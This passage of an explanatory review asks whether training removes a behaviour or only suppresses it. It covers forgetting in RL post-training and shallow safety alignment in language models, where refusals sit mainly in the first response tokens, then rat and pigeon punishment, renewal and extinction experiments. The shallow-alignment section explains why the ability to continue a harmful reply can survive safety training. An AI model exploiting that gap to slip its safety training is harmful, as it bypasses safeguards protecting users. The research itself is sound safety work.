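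Two papers suggest that reinforcement learning can disturb a network less than supervised training does. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) simulated both kinds of training on simple bell-shaped distributions. Supervised training caused less forgetting when the original distribution had a single peak, but reinforcement learning caused less when there were several, as is probably the case in language models. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined circuits, the sets of internal components that a task depends on. At peak performance on the new task, reinforcement learning had preserved 15.8 percentage points more of the original circuit than supervised training had. It spread its changes over many attention heads (the parts of a network that move information between tokens), whereas supervised training concentrated the new behavior in a few.

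These findings make it unlikely that reinforcement learning removes all of the machinery behind a penalized behavior. If the behavior relies on general features, most of them will still be in place afterward. The studies provide less evidence about small components that only the penalized behavior used, since such a component could be removed without visibly changing an average over the whole network.

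Models can also lose skills within a single run of reinforcement learning, even when the set of training questions never changes. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) compared the best success rate a model reached on each question with its rate at the end of training. Averaged across questions, Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on competition mathematics, gained 28.2 percentage points by its peak on each question but lost 17.5 of them by the end. Comparing only the start and end of training would show just the net gain of 10.7 points.

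Part of the cause is the order in which a changing model generates its own training data. Shen and colleagues collected successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and used them for supervised training, either in their original order or shuffled. The original order led to more forgetting in all six settings. For Llama 3.2 3B on programming tasks, the loss was 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with shuffling.

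On a set of arithmetic puzzles, forgetting stopped learning altogether. As Qwen2.5-3B lost its earlier solutions, it stopped answering those puzzles correctly, and the advantages fell to zero. Correct answers had become too rare to earn rewards, much as a penalty fades when the penalized behavior becomes rare. Mixing in stored correct answers from earlier in the run raised final accuracy from 31.8% to 58.6%. Shen and colleagues measured only outputs, so the lost solutions may have been gated, removed or some of each.

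They also tested a penalty on KL divergence from the original model, which developers often add to reinforcement learning. This penalty acts on outputs, whereas the pull in the grammar experiments acted on weights. It preserved most solutions in programming, where the original model could already solve nearly every task in 64 attempts. In mathematics it protected less than replaying correct answers did, and at high learning rates it did not reliably prevent training from collapsing. Such a penalty can only preserve what the original model could already do. If the original model also showed the penalized behavior, the KL penalty works against suppressing it.

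### Traces of a lost language

People adopted abroad as small children usually forget their first language, but some relearn its sounds unusually fast as adults. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, recreated this in speech recognition networks. They trained each network on English, French or German for 8,400 updates, then switched abruptly to one of the other two. When a network went from German to French, its accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word dropped to 25.9% within 4,000 updates. It would have scored 25.4% with scrambled audio, so in effect it no longer used the German speech.

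After fully training these networks in French, the researchers taught them German again. The networks reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than networks that had only ever learned French, and in 12.8% fewer steps than networks that had learned English before French. Most of the advantage therefore came from having learned German in particular, not from having learned any earlier language.

The traces were mainly in the lowest four of the 12 layers that process the audio. These four respond to basic properties of sound, and swapping them between networks with and without early German shrank the advantage more than swapping other layers did. The traces also did not fade. The networks' similarity to German-only networks leveled off after about 15,000 updates and stayed there, although the learning rate never decreased. Networks with early English were nearly as similar to German-only networks,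 so part of the trace probably reflects what English and German have in common.

In the grammar experiments, by contrast, representations eventually decayed. The difference may be that French speech still needs low-level sound features, whatever language first shaped them. Like the hidden unit that supports all three cities, these features are still useful, so new training puts little pressure on the network to remove them. Plantinga and colleagues similarly argue that changing the lowest layers disrupts all the higher layers that depend on them.

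Relearning German still took about 86% as many steps as learning it for the first time, so most of what the networks had known was gone, and only a foundation remained. As in the grammar experiments, the networks lost the language because training no longer included it, not because anything penalized it.

### Why the first tokens of a response change most

Updates also change some parts of a response more than others. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with and without safety training on harmful requests. The KL divergence between the two versions was about 1.8 at the first tokens of the response and about 0.5 at later ones. Researchers call this shallow alignment, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes it as typical of current language models.

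A theorem by Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers an explanation. Suppose training assigns each complete response a harm score between 0 and 1 and lowers the expected score, while penalizing KL divergence from the original model. Let h_t be the expected harm once the first t tokens are fixed, averaged over the ways the model itself might continue. Young proves that the contribution of position t to the gradient of expected harm is

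the average, over possible beginnings, of the covariance between h_t and the direction that makes token t more likely

If the choice of token t does not change the expected harm, the covariance is zero and that position gets no training signal. If the first k tokens always determine how harmful a response will be, no position after k gets a training signal. Young calls k the harm horizon.

Suppose a model opens half its responses with a refusal and half by complying. If refusals always end up harmless and compliant openings always end up harmful, the opening moves the expected harm from 0.5 to either 0 or 1. Later tokens don't change it, so the opening gets the whole signal. If one in five responses with a compliant opening later turns harmless instead, the harm score has a variance of 0.24. The opening accounts for 0.16 of that and later tokens for 0.08, so later tokens get some signal too.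 Young shows that the gradient at a position is at most a constant times the square root of that position's share of the variance.

As the example shows, the harm horizon depends on the model's habits as well as the text. A model that never abandons a response after a bad start gets no signal teaching it to do so. Training then leaves its ability to continue such a response unchanged, and the opening tokens act as the gate.

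The theorem assumes a fixed harm score that depends only on the text of the response, whereas real training uses a learned reward model that makes errors and may have its own horizon. The result covers a single prompt and response, not a conversation in which the model could correct itself in its next turn. The strict version also requires early tokens to completely determine the harm score.

Young's further claim, that later tokens end up close to the original model, holds only when the weight on harm is small and each position has its own parameters. Real language models use the same weights at every position, so an update meant for the first token also shifts later ones. Young shows that, beyond the horizon, these side effects are uncorrelated with harm. The late divergence of 0.5 that Bach and colleagues measured is compatible with this version of the theory, but it would not by itself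 show that safety training had worked on those later tokens.

Supervised training needs a different explanation, because it gives every token of a written refusal its own target. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, note that once a response begins with a few words of refusal, even the original model can predict the rest. The softmax gradient is small for a token that is already likely, so most of the learning happens at the start. They prove this for supervised training and DPO, assuming that the original model becomes almost certain of each next token after some position, that certain derivatives stay bounded, and that training takes a fixed number of small steps.

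The first assumption is the weak one. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but leveled off around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues regard this as support for a softer version of their assumption. But a probability of 0.5 is far from certainty, and it makes the bound in their proof too loose to rule anything out.

Shallow alignment also isn't inevitable. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes safety training that works through a model's written reasoning. On safety prompts, the trained model differed strongly from the original throughout the reasoning and the final answer, but it barely changed on general prompts. Young proposes a penalty at every position for failing to return to a refusal after a harmful beginning, which would provide a training signal beyond the horizon. To test whether any such method has worked, Young recommends measuring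 how likely the model is to recover from a harmful beginning at several positions, since a large KL divergence could also come from changes unrelated to safety.

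## Experiments on punishment in animals

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists disagreed about whether punishment weakens a learned response (removal) or only holds it back (gating). They tried to answer this mostly with experiments that gave electric shocks to rats and pigeons.

Edward Thorndike's law of effect, as he stated it in 1913, held that a satisfying result strengthened the connection between a situation and a response, and that an annoying result weakened it. By 1932 he had given up the claim about annoying results. *The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior* (Church, 1963) quotes his later conclusion that punishing a connection "weakened it little or not at all". He came to believe that punishment worked indirectly, for example by making the learner afraid of an object or jump back from a place.

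His evidence covered only a narrow range of punishments. Estes (1967), in *Outline of a Theory of Punishment*, notes that the studies behind this change of mind involved little or no pain. The experimenter usually just indicated that a response was wrong.

### Skinner's slapping lever

Skinner (1938), in *The Behavior of Organisms*, tested punishment on rats that had learned to press a lever for food. When the food stops, a trained rat keeps pressing for some time at a falling rate. Skinner described this as the emptying of a "reflex reserve", a stock of responses that rewards fill and unrewarded presses use up. Punishment could then reduce pressing either by removing responses from the reserve or by slowing their release while leaving the reserve intact. He compared the first to forgetting and the second to repression.

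Counting lever presses after the food stops can show whether punishment removes presses or only delays them. Suppose a rat would make 200 more presses if it were not punished. If ten slaps remove five presses each, the rat will make only 150, however long the experimenter waits. If the slaps only delay presses, the rat will fall behind an unpunished one but eventually reach the same total of 200.

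In Skinner's apparatus, an electric hammer struck the lever as the rat pressed it, so that the lever slapped the rat's paws. Two groups of four rats first spent three days earning food at intervals. The food then stopped, and both groups had two hours with the lever on each of two days. For one group, every press in the first ten minutes brought a slap. These rats pressed less for a while, but by the end of the second day the two groups had made practically the same average number of presses. The slapped rats had pressed about 25% less per food pellet beforehand, so without the slaps they should have made fewer presses than the other group. Skinner concluded that the slap caused an emotional state that suppressed pressing for a time and left the reserve of responses intact.

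Longer punishment gave a less clear result. Four rats received a slap for every press during the last 40 minutes of one daily session and throughout the next. After a short burst of faster pressing they almost stopped, and they showed little or no recovery on the single slap-free day that followed. This suggests that punishment removed the behavior, but Skinner disagreed. He argued that so much slapping could have conditioned the emotional state almost to its maximum, and that the rats then pressed too rarely for it to wear off. His explanation is plausible, but one day of recovery is too little to tell which explanation is right.

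The slap was also a weak punishment. When Skinner alternated slaps with food pellets, twelve rats slowed significantly on only one day out of four. Two of the three groups later kept up their usual rate even when every press brought a slap. Skinner acknowledged that a strong shock might not be comparable, but he doubted that it would reveal true subtraction, and noted that its emotional effect might last long enough to hide whether any had occurred.

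### Estes's electric shocks

In experiments published in 1944, Estes tested whether more severe punishment would affect behavior as strongly and uniformly as reward does. He gave rats an electric shock for pressing a lever that had previously brought food. The rats reliably pressed the lever less, and their pressing stayed low for longer when the shock was stronger or the punishment period was longer.

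Church summarizes three of these experiments, which measured how many presses and how much time the rats took to meet a set criterion for having stopped. Ten minutes of mild shock changed neither. Ten minutes of severe shock reduced the number of presses but not the time, and an hour of severe shock reduced both. By Skinner's method of counting, severe shock did subtract responses, and for a while Estes thought punishment might be the opposite of reward after all.

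He changed his mind because of how the responses recovered. In one experiment, a control group and a punished group were trained for one hour, with food available every four minutes, and a second punished group was trained for five hours. All the rats then stopped receiving food, and for the first 40 minutes the punished rats were shocked for every press. On each of the next four days, all the rats spent an hour with neither food nor shock. The control group's pressing declined steadily each day. The punished rats started far lower but then pressed more, with those trained for one hour reaching the control group's level and those trained for five hours exceeding it.

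Estes argued that if punishment only sped up extinction, the punished rats' pressing should have kept falling and never crossed the control curve. The crossing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rats that pressed more than the control group had five times as much training, and no unpunished group had the same amount. The one-hour rats are the fairer comparison, and their pressing still recovered while the control group's declined.

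In 1941 Estes and Skinner found that a signal that regularly preceded an unavoidable shock suppressed whatever a rat was doing for food. They called this a conditioned emotional response, which is roughly what people mean by fear. Estes thought the same process might hold back punished responses. If so, shocks should suppress lever pressing even when pressing did not cause them. To test this, he gave some rats shocks about every 30 seconds, avoiding moments when they were pressing or had just pressed. Their pressing fell by about as much as that of punished rats.

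He also tried to reduce the rats' fear without letting them press the lever. After ten minutes of punishment, one group spent two separate one-hour sessions in the box with the lever removed, while another group stayed out of the box. When the lever returned, the first group's pressing recovered much faster. The rats could not have relearned lever pressing during those sessions, so the result is good evidence that much of the response remained but was suppressed by fear of the box.

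Azrin and Holz proposed a different explanation in 1966. In the original experiments, shock came only when food had stopped, so it could have signaled that pressing was useless. If so, the rats tried again after the shocks ended because the signal was gone. Pigeons can use shock as a signal. Church describes an experiment in which Holz and Azrin gave pigeons some sessions with both food and shock and others with neither. When the food later stopped for good, the birds pecked far faster if pecking brought shocks, because they had learned to associate shock with food.

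In *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment*, Shahan, Sutton and colleagues (2023) added and removed shock in different phases of extinction to test whether it affects responding as a signal or through its unpleasantness. They found some evidence that shock acted as a signal, but attributed most of the changes in responding to its unpleasantness. Under either explanation, the rats could still press the lever and retained some tendency to do so.

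### How long strong punishment can last

By the 1950s many psychologists considered it settled that punishment has only temporary effects. Solomon called this a legend in *Punishment*, an address printed in 1964. He accepted that responses had recovered in Skinner's and Estes's experiments, but faulted psychologists for treating the effects of particular punishments as a general law. Estes's results with an hour of severe shock had already suggested that punishment can have lasting effects.

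The effect of punishment depends heavily on its intensity. Solomon reports an orderly sequence of effects as shocks to rats, cats and dogs increase from about 0.1 to 4 milliamperes. The weakest shocks only attract attention or serve as a signal. Stronger shocks suppress a food-rewarded response temporarily, still stronger ones suppress it partly but lastingly, and the strongest stop it with no observable recovery. Church reviews two sets of experiments that fit the same pattern, and in both the response continued to earn food.

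| Experiment | Shock | Effect on the response |
|---|---|---|
| Karsh: rats running down an alley | 75 volts | no clear change |
| | 150 volts | slower, but did not stop |
| | 300 or 600 volts | stopped within a few trials |
| Azrin: pigeons pecking a key | 10 volts | no apparent change |
| | 80 volts | slower, but did not stop |
| | 130 volts | stopped completely |

The voltages in the two rows aren't comparable, because Azrin's pigeons had electrodes implanted in their backs. Karsh put a 250,000-ohm resistance in series with each rat, which limited the current to 0.3 milliamperes at 75 volts, 0.6 at 150 volts and 2.4 at 600 volts. Her shocks lasted a tenth of a second, and the rats had one trial a day for 40 days.

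Those figures describe responding while punishment continued. Fewer experiments tested what happened after punishment ended, but some found very long-lasting effects. Lichtenstein trained ten dogs to eat while standing in a restraining frame, then shocked each dog's foreleg at 85 volts for two seconds when it began to eat. The dogs stopped eating after an average of 1.7 shocks and did not eat there again in 60 trials over the next three days. Masserman gave cats a shock or a blast of air at the moment they ate, and most refused food in the apparatus for months, even when severely hungry.

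In 1967, Boe and Church punished rats for lever pressing during a short period early in extinction and then left them unpunished, as Skinner had done, but used electric shock over a wide range of intensities. Strong shock reduced the total number of presses, and the rats never made up the difference. This contradicts the general claim that punished responses are only postponed, but it does not explain why the responses did not return.

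Intensity is not the only thing that matters. Azrin and Holz concluded in their 1966 review that punishment works best when it is intense from the start, follows the response at once and follows it every time. The experiments in Church support each condition:

- Kamin punished rats for crossing a box to avoid a shock. The longer he delayed the punishment, up to 40 seconds, the more crossings they made before stopping.
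- Pigeons that stopped pecking when nearly every peck brought a shock could keep going when only a few did.
- Miller's rats withstood a 335-volt shock much better if he had raised the voltage gradually over 75 earlier trials. The gradual exposure did not help when he gave it in a different apparatus.

Punishment is more likely to suppress a behavior lastingly when the animal has another way to get the reward. Solomon describes rats that had learned one route to food, were punished for taking it, and then found a new route open. They did not go back to the old one. In many of the experiments where responses recovered, the animals had no other way to get food, so they had to risk a shock or stay hungry.

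### Fear, competing responses or lost value

The main theories disagree about what the animal learns from punishment, and so about what would have to change for the response to return.

Estes's fear theory did not easily explain the results on timing and contingency. If fear of the box or a signal were enough to suppress a response, it should hardly matter whether the shock depended on that response. Church describes an experiment in which Hunt and Brady gave rats 1.5-milliampere shocks in connection with a three-minute signal. One group received a shock for every press during the signal, while the other received two unavoidable shocks at the end of it. Both groups almost stopped pressing during the signal, but the rats with unavoidable shocks crouched, froze and defecated, while the punished rats kept starting to press and breaking off. The punished rats' suppression also spread less to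 periods without the signal and disappeared sooner once the shocks ended.

Estes may therefore have found that the two kinds of shock had similar effects because the shocks were severe. A very strong shock stops nearly all pressing under either arrangement, so a difference cannot appear. Another study found that at 0.28 milliamperes, a shock that depended on the press suppressed pressing, but a signal for shock did not.

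Later work suggests that fear comes first and more specific learning follows. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* (Marchant, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with two levers, only one of which brought shock. At first, the rats froze when either lever appeared. In later sessions they froze less, avoided the punished lever and pressed the safe one more. General fear cannot explain this pattern, since it would suppress pressing on both levers.

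Other theorists held that punishment works by teaching the animal to do something else. Edwin Guthrie emphasized the movement that the punishment itself provokes. He remarked that when training a dog to jump through a hoop, it matters whether one applies the punishment to the front or the rear. O. H. Mowrer proposed that starting a punished act arouses fear and stopping brings relief, which rewards the animal for stopping. The original response remains, but the animal performs a new one instead.

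According to Dunham (1971), any theory that punishment works through alternative behavior needs evidence that such behavior develops and persists during punishment, and that it causes the decline in the punished response. He found no direct evidence for either. Estes added that strong punishment suppresses a response within a few trials, whereas rats often learn to avoid a shock by a specific action only with great difficulty. Such slow avoidance learning can't readily explain the rapid suppression.

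The remaining possibility, which is closest to Thorndike's original law, is that punishment subtracts directly from the value of the response. Choice experiments can distinguish this from the competing-response theory. Suppose a pigeon earns 40 pieces of food an hour on one key and 20 on another, and divides its pecks in the same proportion, with 67% going to the first key. Both keys then begin to deliver shocks equally often, and the shocks on each key are worth 10 pieces of food an hour.

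Suppose two keys are worth 40 and 20 to a pigeon, so that the better key gets about 67% of its pecks, and shocks worth 10 are then added to each key. If shocks subtract value from the key that delivers them, the keys are now worth 30 and 10, and the better key's share rises to 75%. If shocks on one key instead drive the bird toward the other, each key gains 10, the values become 50 and 30, and the better key's share falls to about 63%. De Villiers and Farley each reported experiments of this kind with pigeons in 1980, and in both the preference for the better key became stronger, as subtraction predicts.

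These experiments measure choices, so they don't show where the subtraction happens. The shocks might reduce the stored value of pecking for food, which would be a form of removal. Or the bird might keep separate records of food and shock and combine them each time it chooses. Both would produce the same percentages, but in the second case the record of food would be available again as soon as the shock no longer seemed to apply.

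In his revised theory, Estes held that punishment gates a learned response rather than removing it. He proposed that the response occurs only when its cue coincides with activity from a drive such as hunger, which he called an amplifier. Signals of pain inhibit the hunger amplifier, so the cue no longer produces the response, although the association between them is unchanged. The theory explains why a signal for shock suppresses lever pressing for food but can increase lever pressing that an animal has learned in order to avoid shock, because in the latter case pain and the response draw on the same drive. Estes came to think that psychologists had misunderstood reward as much as punishment, by assuming that it simply strengthens a connection.

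### Renewal after punishment

Renewal, the return of a suppressed response when the context changes, is a more direct test of whether the original learning is still there. In the usual design, researchers train an animal to respond in context A, punish the response in context B, which has different sights, sounds or smells, and then return the animal to context A.

Solomon describes early runway experiments in which rats completely stopped running down an alley for food after being shocked there, but ran again in a similar alley. He suspected that the design favored recovery because the rats had practiced running toward the food as a long sequence of movements, but had never practiced an equally long escape from the shock. Even so, the result shows that a response completely suppressed in one place is not necessarily lost.

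Marchant and colleagues review experiments in which rats first learn to press a lever for alcohol in context A. In context B, presses still bring alcohol but sometimes also a foot shock, and the rats press less. When later tested in both contexts without alcohol or shock, the rats press more in A than in B, an effect called renewal. Renewal also occurs with cocaine, and Bouton and Schepers found it with food. They also found it in a third context, where the rats had neither learned to press nor been punished, so leaving the context of punishment can be enough to bring the behavior back.

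Fear of context B does not explain the suppression in these experiments. Random shocks there did not change how much alcohol the rats took. In the food and cocaine experiments, a second group of rats received shocks whenever a punished partner earned them, and this group kept pressing as before. Church warned in 1963 that pairing animals this way can exaggerate the difference between groups. If the punished partner is more sensitive, it soon stops pressing, and the other animal then gets no more shocks. But a sensitive rat in the second group could still slow down when it received shocks, so this bias is unlikely to explain why that group showed no effect at all.

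Responses also show renewal after extinction, and with similar training the effect is about as strong as it is after punishment. In extinction, the animal learns that a press brings nothing, and the place where it learns this seems to inhibit the response directly. In punishment, the reward continues, and the animal learns that the press also has an unpleasant result. It's not yet clear whether this difference in learning also makes renewal work differently.

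Brain studies show both overlap and differences between the two procedures. Marchant and colleagues report that temporarily silencing the lateral hypothalamus, a region involved in motivation, reduces renewal of alcohol seeking after either procedure. Blocking one type of dopamine receptor in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, does the same.

After extinction, silencing the basolateral amygdala, which helps animals learn about threats and rewards, reduces renewal of cocaine seeking in context A and has no effect in context B. After punishment, silencing it increases cocaine seeking in both contexts. The rats in context B were still in the place of punishment and had no new training with the drug, so part of the tendency to seek cocaine must have been present all along, and activity in the amygdala was helping to hold it back.

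Most of these experiments used occasional shocks of a kind animals can recover from. They don't show that a response would also return after the intense, consistent punishment that Azrin and Holz described.

### What lasting suppression can prove

*Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* points out that a drop in lever pressing alone reveals little about its cause. An animal can press less because it associates the lever with shock or because it fears its surroundings, and neither requires any loss of the association with food.

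A rat that stops touching the lever after severe punishment cannot find out that the punishment has ended, so its fear can last indefinitely. Skinner gave this reason for discounting the low response rate after prolonged slapping. Estes's experiment supports his explanation, since rats recovered faster after two hours in the box without the lever than after the same time away from the box. Months without a response are therefore weak evidence that the behavior has been removed, unless the animal has also encountered the relevant cues without being punished.

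The most dramatic cases of suppression are the strongest argument against inferring removal. Solomon mentions preliminary observations of puppies that experimenters had swatted with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded for eating pellets. The puppies ate pellets eagerly but would starve when only horsemeat was available. Punishment completely controlled when they ate, but it had plainly not destroyed their hunger or their ability to eat.

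Permanent loss of lever presses, as in Boe and Church's experiment, is harder to interpret. The shocks may have weakened the association between pressing and food, or fear may have kept the rats away from the lever until pressing would have faded anyway for lack of food. A relearning test could distinguish these explanations, but only once the fear had gone. Skinner's rats, which had been slapped over a long period, resumed pressing when food returned, at a pace much like that of their earlier training with food at intervals, but he had no untrained rats for comparison. Solomon raised the same difficulty about Thorndike, who had no way to tell a weakened habit from one that another response had displaced.

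## Experiments on extinction

Extinction is the fading of a response after its usual outcome stops. It is often easier to interpret than severe punishment because the animal keeps encountering the relevant cue and finding that nothing follows.

Many of the experiments concern conditioned fear. A rat hears a tone followed by a foot shock, and soon it freezes (stops all movement except breathing) whenever the tone plays. The experimenter then plays the tone without the shock until the freezing fades. In these experiments, fear is the learned response, not something that suppresses another response.

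An extinguished response can come back after a delay (spontaneous recovery), in a different place (renewal), after a reminder of the original outcome (reinstatement), or after very little retraining (rapid reacquisition). Psychologists usually take these effects as signs that extinction did not erase the original learning.

### How extinguished responses return

Spontaneous recovery requires only the passage of time. *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Gershman and colleagues in which 16 rats heard a tone paired with a shock three times and, a day later, heard the tone 24 times without shock. The next day, the tone produced no more freezing than it had at the end of extinction. Thirty days later, it produced significantly more, although the rats had received no shocks in between.

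Renewal requires a change of context. In *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, Benavides, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) trained six rats in a chamber with five levers, where pressing the middle one sometimes brought condensed milk. After 15 sessions, the rats moved to a chamber with different lights, walls and smells, and the milk stopped. Over six sessions, pressing fell from 3–20 presses a minute to under 0.5 for most rats. When they returned to the first chamber, still without milk, all six rats pressed more in the first two sessions than they had in the last two sessions of extinction.

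The effect was small and brief. In the first session back, pressing reached at most a quarter of its training rate, and after two sessions it had faded again. Extinction had scattered the rats' presses across the five levers, but when they returned, most rats' presses followed a pattern more like the one from training. A general rise in activity would not explain this change.

Renewal designs are usually named for the contexts of training, extinction and testing, in that order, so this was an ABA experiment. In *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding*, Khoo, Sciascia and colleagues (2020) compared three designs in rats that had learned to check a fluid port when a sound signaled alcohol or sugar water. They also listed earlier studies that used rewards.

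| Design | Training | Extinction | Test | Rats that responded more at test | Earlier studies that found renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | A | B | A | 19 of 23 | 15 of 15 |
| ABC | A | B | C | 15 of 23 | 8 of 9, and the ninth with sugar but not alcohol |
| AAB | A | A | B | 6 of 23 | 5 of 11 |

Only the ABA result was statistically significant in Khoo and colleagues' own data. Returning to the place of training reliably revives a response, while merely leaving the place of extinction has a weaker and less consistent effect.

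In reinstatement, an extinguished response returns after the outcome is presented again without the cue. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Extinction-restraint intervention eradicates fear memory encoded in BLA engram cells*, gave mice three pairings of tone and shock, then 12 tones without shock on each of three days. The next day, 12 mice received three shocks without the tone, and 12 others spent time in a different chamber without shocks. When the tone played a day later, the mice that had received the extra shocks froze more than the others. This is weaker evidence that the original fear memory survived extinction than a return without any new shock would be, since recent shocks might make mice more fearful in general.

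In rapid reacquisition, the experimenter pairs the cue and the outcome again, and the response returns in fewer trials than it first took to learn. Khoo and colleagues gave their rats 19 sessions of training, 12 of extinction and then only five of retraining before a second test. The retraining was apparently enough for their purpose, but they had no newly trained rats for comparison, so the experiment does not measure how much the earlier training sped up relearning.

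### Extinction as unlearning

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the best-known mathematical theory of conditioning in 1972. It gives each cue an associative strength, which is how strongly the animal expects the outcome when the cue appears. After each trial,

change in strength = learning rate × (outcome − prediction)

The outcome is 1 if the shock comes and 0 if it does not. With a learning rate of 0.5, three pairings followed by four tones alone give these values:

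| Trial | Shock? | Prediction | Outcome − prediction | New strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0 | +1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | yes | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | yes | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0.88 |
| 4 | no | 0.88 | −0.88 | 0.44 |
| 5 | no | 0.44 | −0.44 | 0.22 |
| 6 | no | 0.22 | −0.22 | 0.11 |
| 7 | no | 0.11 | −0.11 | 0.05 |

After 24 tones without shock, as in Gershman and colleagues' experiment, the strength would be below one ten-millionth. The equation doesn't change the strength during a month without trials, so the model predicts that the rats will freeze no more on day 30 than at the end of extinction. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes the model's main weakness as its prediction that extinction erases the association.

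The model explains renewal better if the context counts as a cue. When several cues are present, their strengths add up to one prediction, and the error in that prediction changes all of them. Suppose the tone has a strength of 0.88 and extinction takes place in a new chamber with a strength of 0. On the first trial without shock, both fall by 0.44, leaving the tone at 0.44 and the chamber at −0.44. The total is now zero, so learning stops with half of the tone's strength intact. Outside that chamber, the tone again predicts shock, with a strength of 0.44.

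*Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* extends this idea to spontaneous recovery by letting the chamber's negative strength decay with time. If that strength faded from −0.44 to zero, fear would return in the same chamber. The revised model also predicts less recovery over time when the test is elsewhere, because the inhibition was never active there. But with this decay, extinction in the model is no longer simple unlearning.

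Rapid reacquisition is weaker evidence against unlearning than it seems, because partial unlearning can also produce it. Suppose a rat freezes only when the tone's strength exceeds 0.6. The rat first needs two pairings to learn to freeze, as the table shows. Two extinction trials then lower the strength to 0.22 and the rat stops freezing, but a single pairing raises the strength to 0.61 and the rat freezes again. It relearns in half as many trials even though extinction has erased three quarters of the association and nothing is inhibiting the rest.

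Vafidis and Rangel (2024), in *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases*, found the same effect in a simulated network of neurons. After extinction, the network relearned its original association faster than it learned to associate the same cue with a new outcome, because the neurons' learned activity had not quite fallen to zero. The paper's discussion contradicts this result, stating that unlearning of this kind does not allow faster reacquisition. The model cannot produce spontaneous recovery.

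An experienced animal may also relearn faster because it already knows the chamber or pays more attention to the tone. Fast relearning therefore needs support from a test in which the response returns without new pairings.

### Inhibition that depends on context

Ivan Pavlov discovered spontaneous recovery in dogs that salivated at a signal for food. When food no longer followed the signal, the response faded, then partly returned after a rest. He proposed that extinction adds inhibition and leaves the original learning in place. If the inhibition fades sooner than the learning, the response comes back. However, time alone does not explain renewal, because a response can return in one chamber while remaining suppressed in another.

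Mark Bouton proposed that the inhibition depends on context. In his account, extinction creates a second memory, which competes with the first when the animal meets the cue. The context helps determine which memory the animal retrieves, and the second is easiest to retrieve where and when the animal learned it.

This explains renewal directly, including renewal after punishment. On this account, spontaneous recovery is a kind of renewal in which the passage of time changes the context. In reinstatement, the shocks make the surroundings seem dangerous again, which fits the finding that they restore the response more effectively when given in the test chamber than in another one. New pairings of tone and shock can also act as a context because they resemble the original training, so rapid reacquisition may be partly renewal. Reacquisition can be slower if extinction included occasional pairings.

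The weak AAB results are harder to explain, because leaving the place of extinction should be enough to revive the response. Khoo and colleagues suggest that extinction in the training context also weakens the animal's association between that place and the reward, which could produce stronger inhibition that carries over to other places. The training context may also help to revive the response in ABA designs. It does not make rats check the port more often in general, since they checked no more during a second sound that had never signaled a drink.

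The recovery effects may not all have the same mechanism. According to studies reviewed in *Sex-dependent effects of chronic exercise on cognitive flexibility but not hippocampal Bdnf*, damage to the fornix, a bundle of fibers leading from the hippocampus, can abolish reinstatement but not renewal or spontaneous recovery. Damage to the hippocampus itself can abolish renewal but not reinstatement.

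### Inferring that the situation has changed

Bouton's account does not specify when an animal will form a second memory instead of changing the first. Latent-cause theory is an attempt to explain this. According to the theory, the animal infers a hidden situation, or latent cause, that explains what it observes, and updates only what it expects in that situation.

Suppose a rat expects a shock after 90% of tones in a dangerous situation and after 5% in a new one. Before the first extinction trial, it gives the dangerous situation a probability of 0.9 and a new one 0.1. When no shock comes, Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by how likely that observation was:

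- dangerous situation: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
- new situation: 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095

The old and new situations are now about equally likely. If the rat's expectation of shock in each situation stays the same, a second tone without shock makes the new situation ten times as likely as the old one. The rat then assigns further safe tones to the new situation, and its expectation of shock in the old one stays high.

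Song and colleagues' model also gives more weight to recently active situations. A day after extinction, the safe situation is much more recent than the dangerous one. After 30 days, both are about equally distant in time, so the rat considers both and freezes more. A reminder shock is also evidence that the dangerous situation has returned.

If an abrupt change causes the animal to form a second memory, a gradual change should let it revise the first. Gershman and colleagues tested this by pairing five of the 24 extinction tones with shocks. The gradual extinction group received shocks on trials 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so the shocks became less frequent. A comparison group received them on trials 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so they became more frequent before stopping. Both groups ended with nine tones without shocks.

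Fear returned least in the rats given gradual extinction, in tests of both spontaneous recovery and reinstatement, even though they had received five more shocks than rats given ordinary extinction. The basic Rescorla-Wagner model cannot explain this difference, because nine safe tones would bring the strength of the tone-shock association close to zero in every group. Other researchers have replicated the benefit in people. In rodents, replacing the strong shock with weak ones during extinction also reduced renewal and spontaneous recovery.

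This experiment is better evidence for the general idea than for the particular model. The original latent-cause model could not explain why the two schedules of shocks had different effects. Song and colleagues added assumptions, including that rats settle on the single most likely explanation between sessions, until their version could. They also adjusted the model's parameters to match the results. Their model correctly predicts the order of the groups but not how much they freeze.

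### Tracing the neurons involved

Researchers can now label the neurons that are active while an animal learns and later switch them on or off. The label is a protein that makes the cells respond to light or a drug. If the labeled cells store part of the memory, they form an engram, the memory's physical trace.

Li and colleagues labeled cells in the basolateral amygdala while mice learned to fear the tone. After three days of extinction, activating these cells with light made the mice freeze as much as mice that had not gone through extinction. Activating cells labeled during a different stressful experience, defeat by another mouse, did not increase freezing. In the reinstatement experiment, the tone also reactivated more of the original fear cells in mice that had received the reminder shocks.

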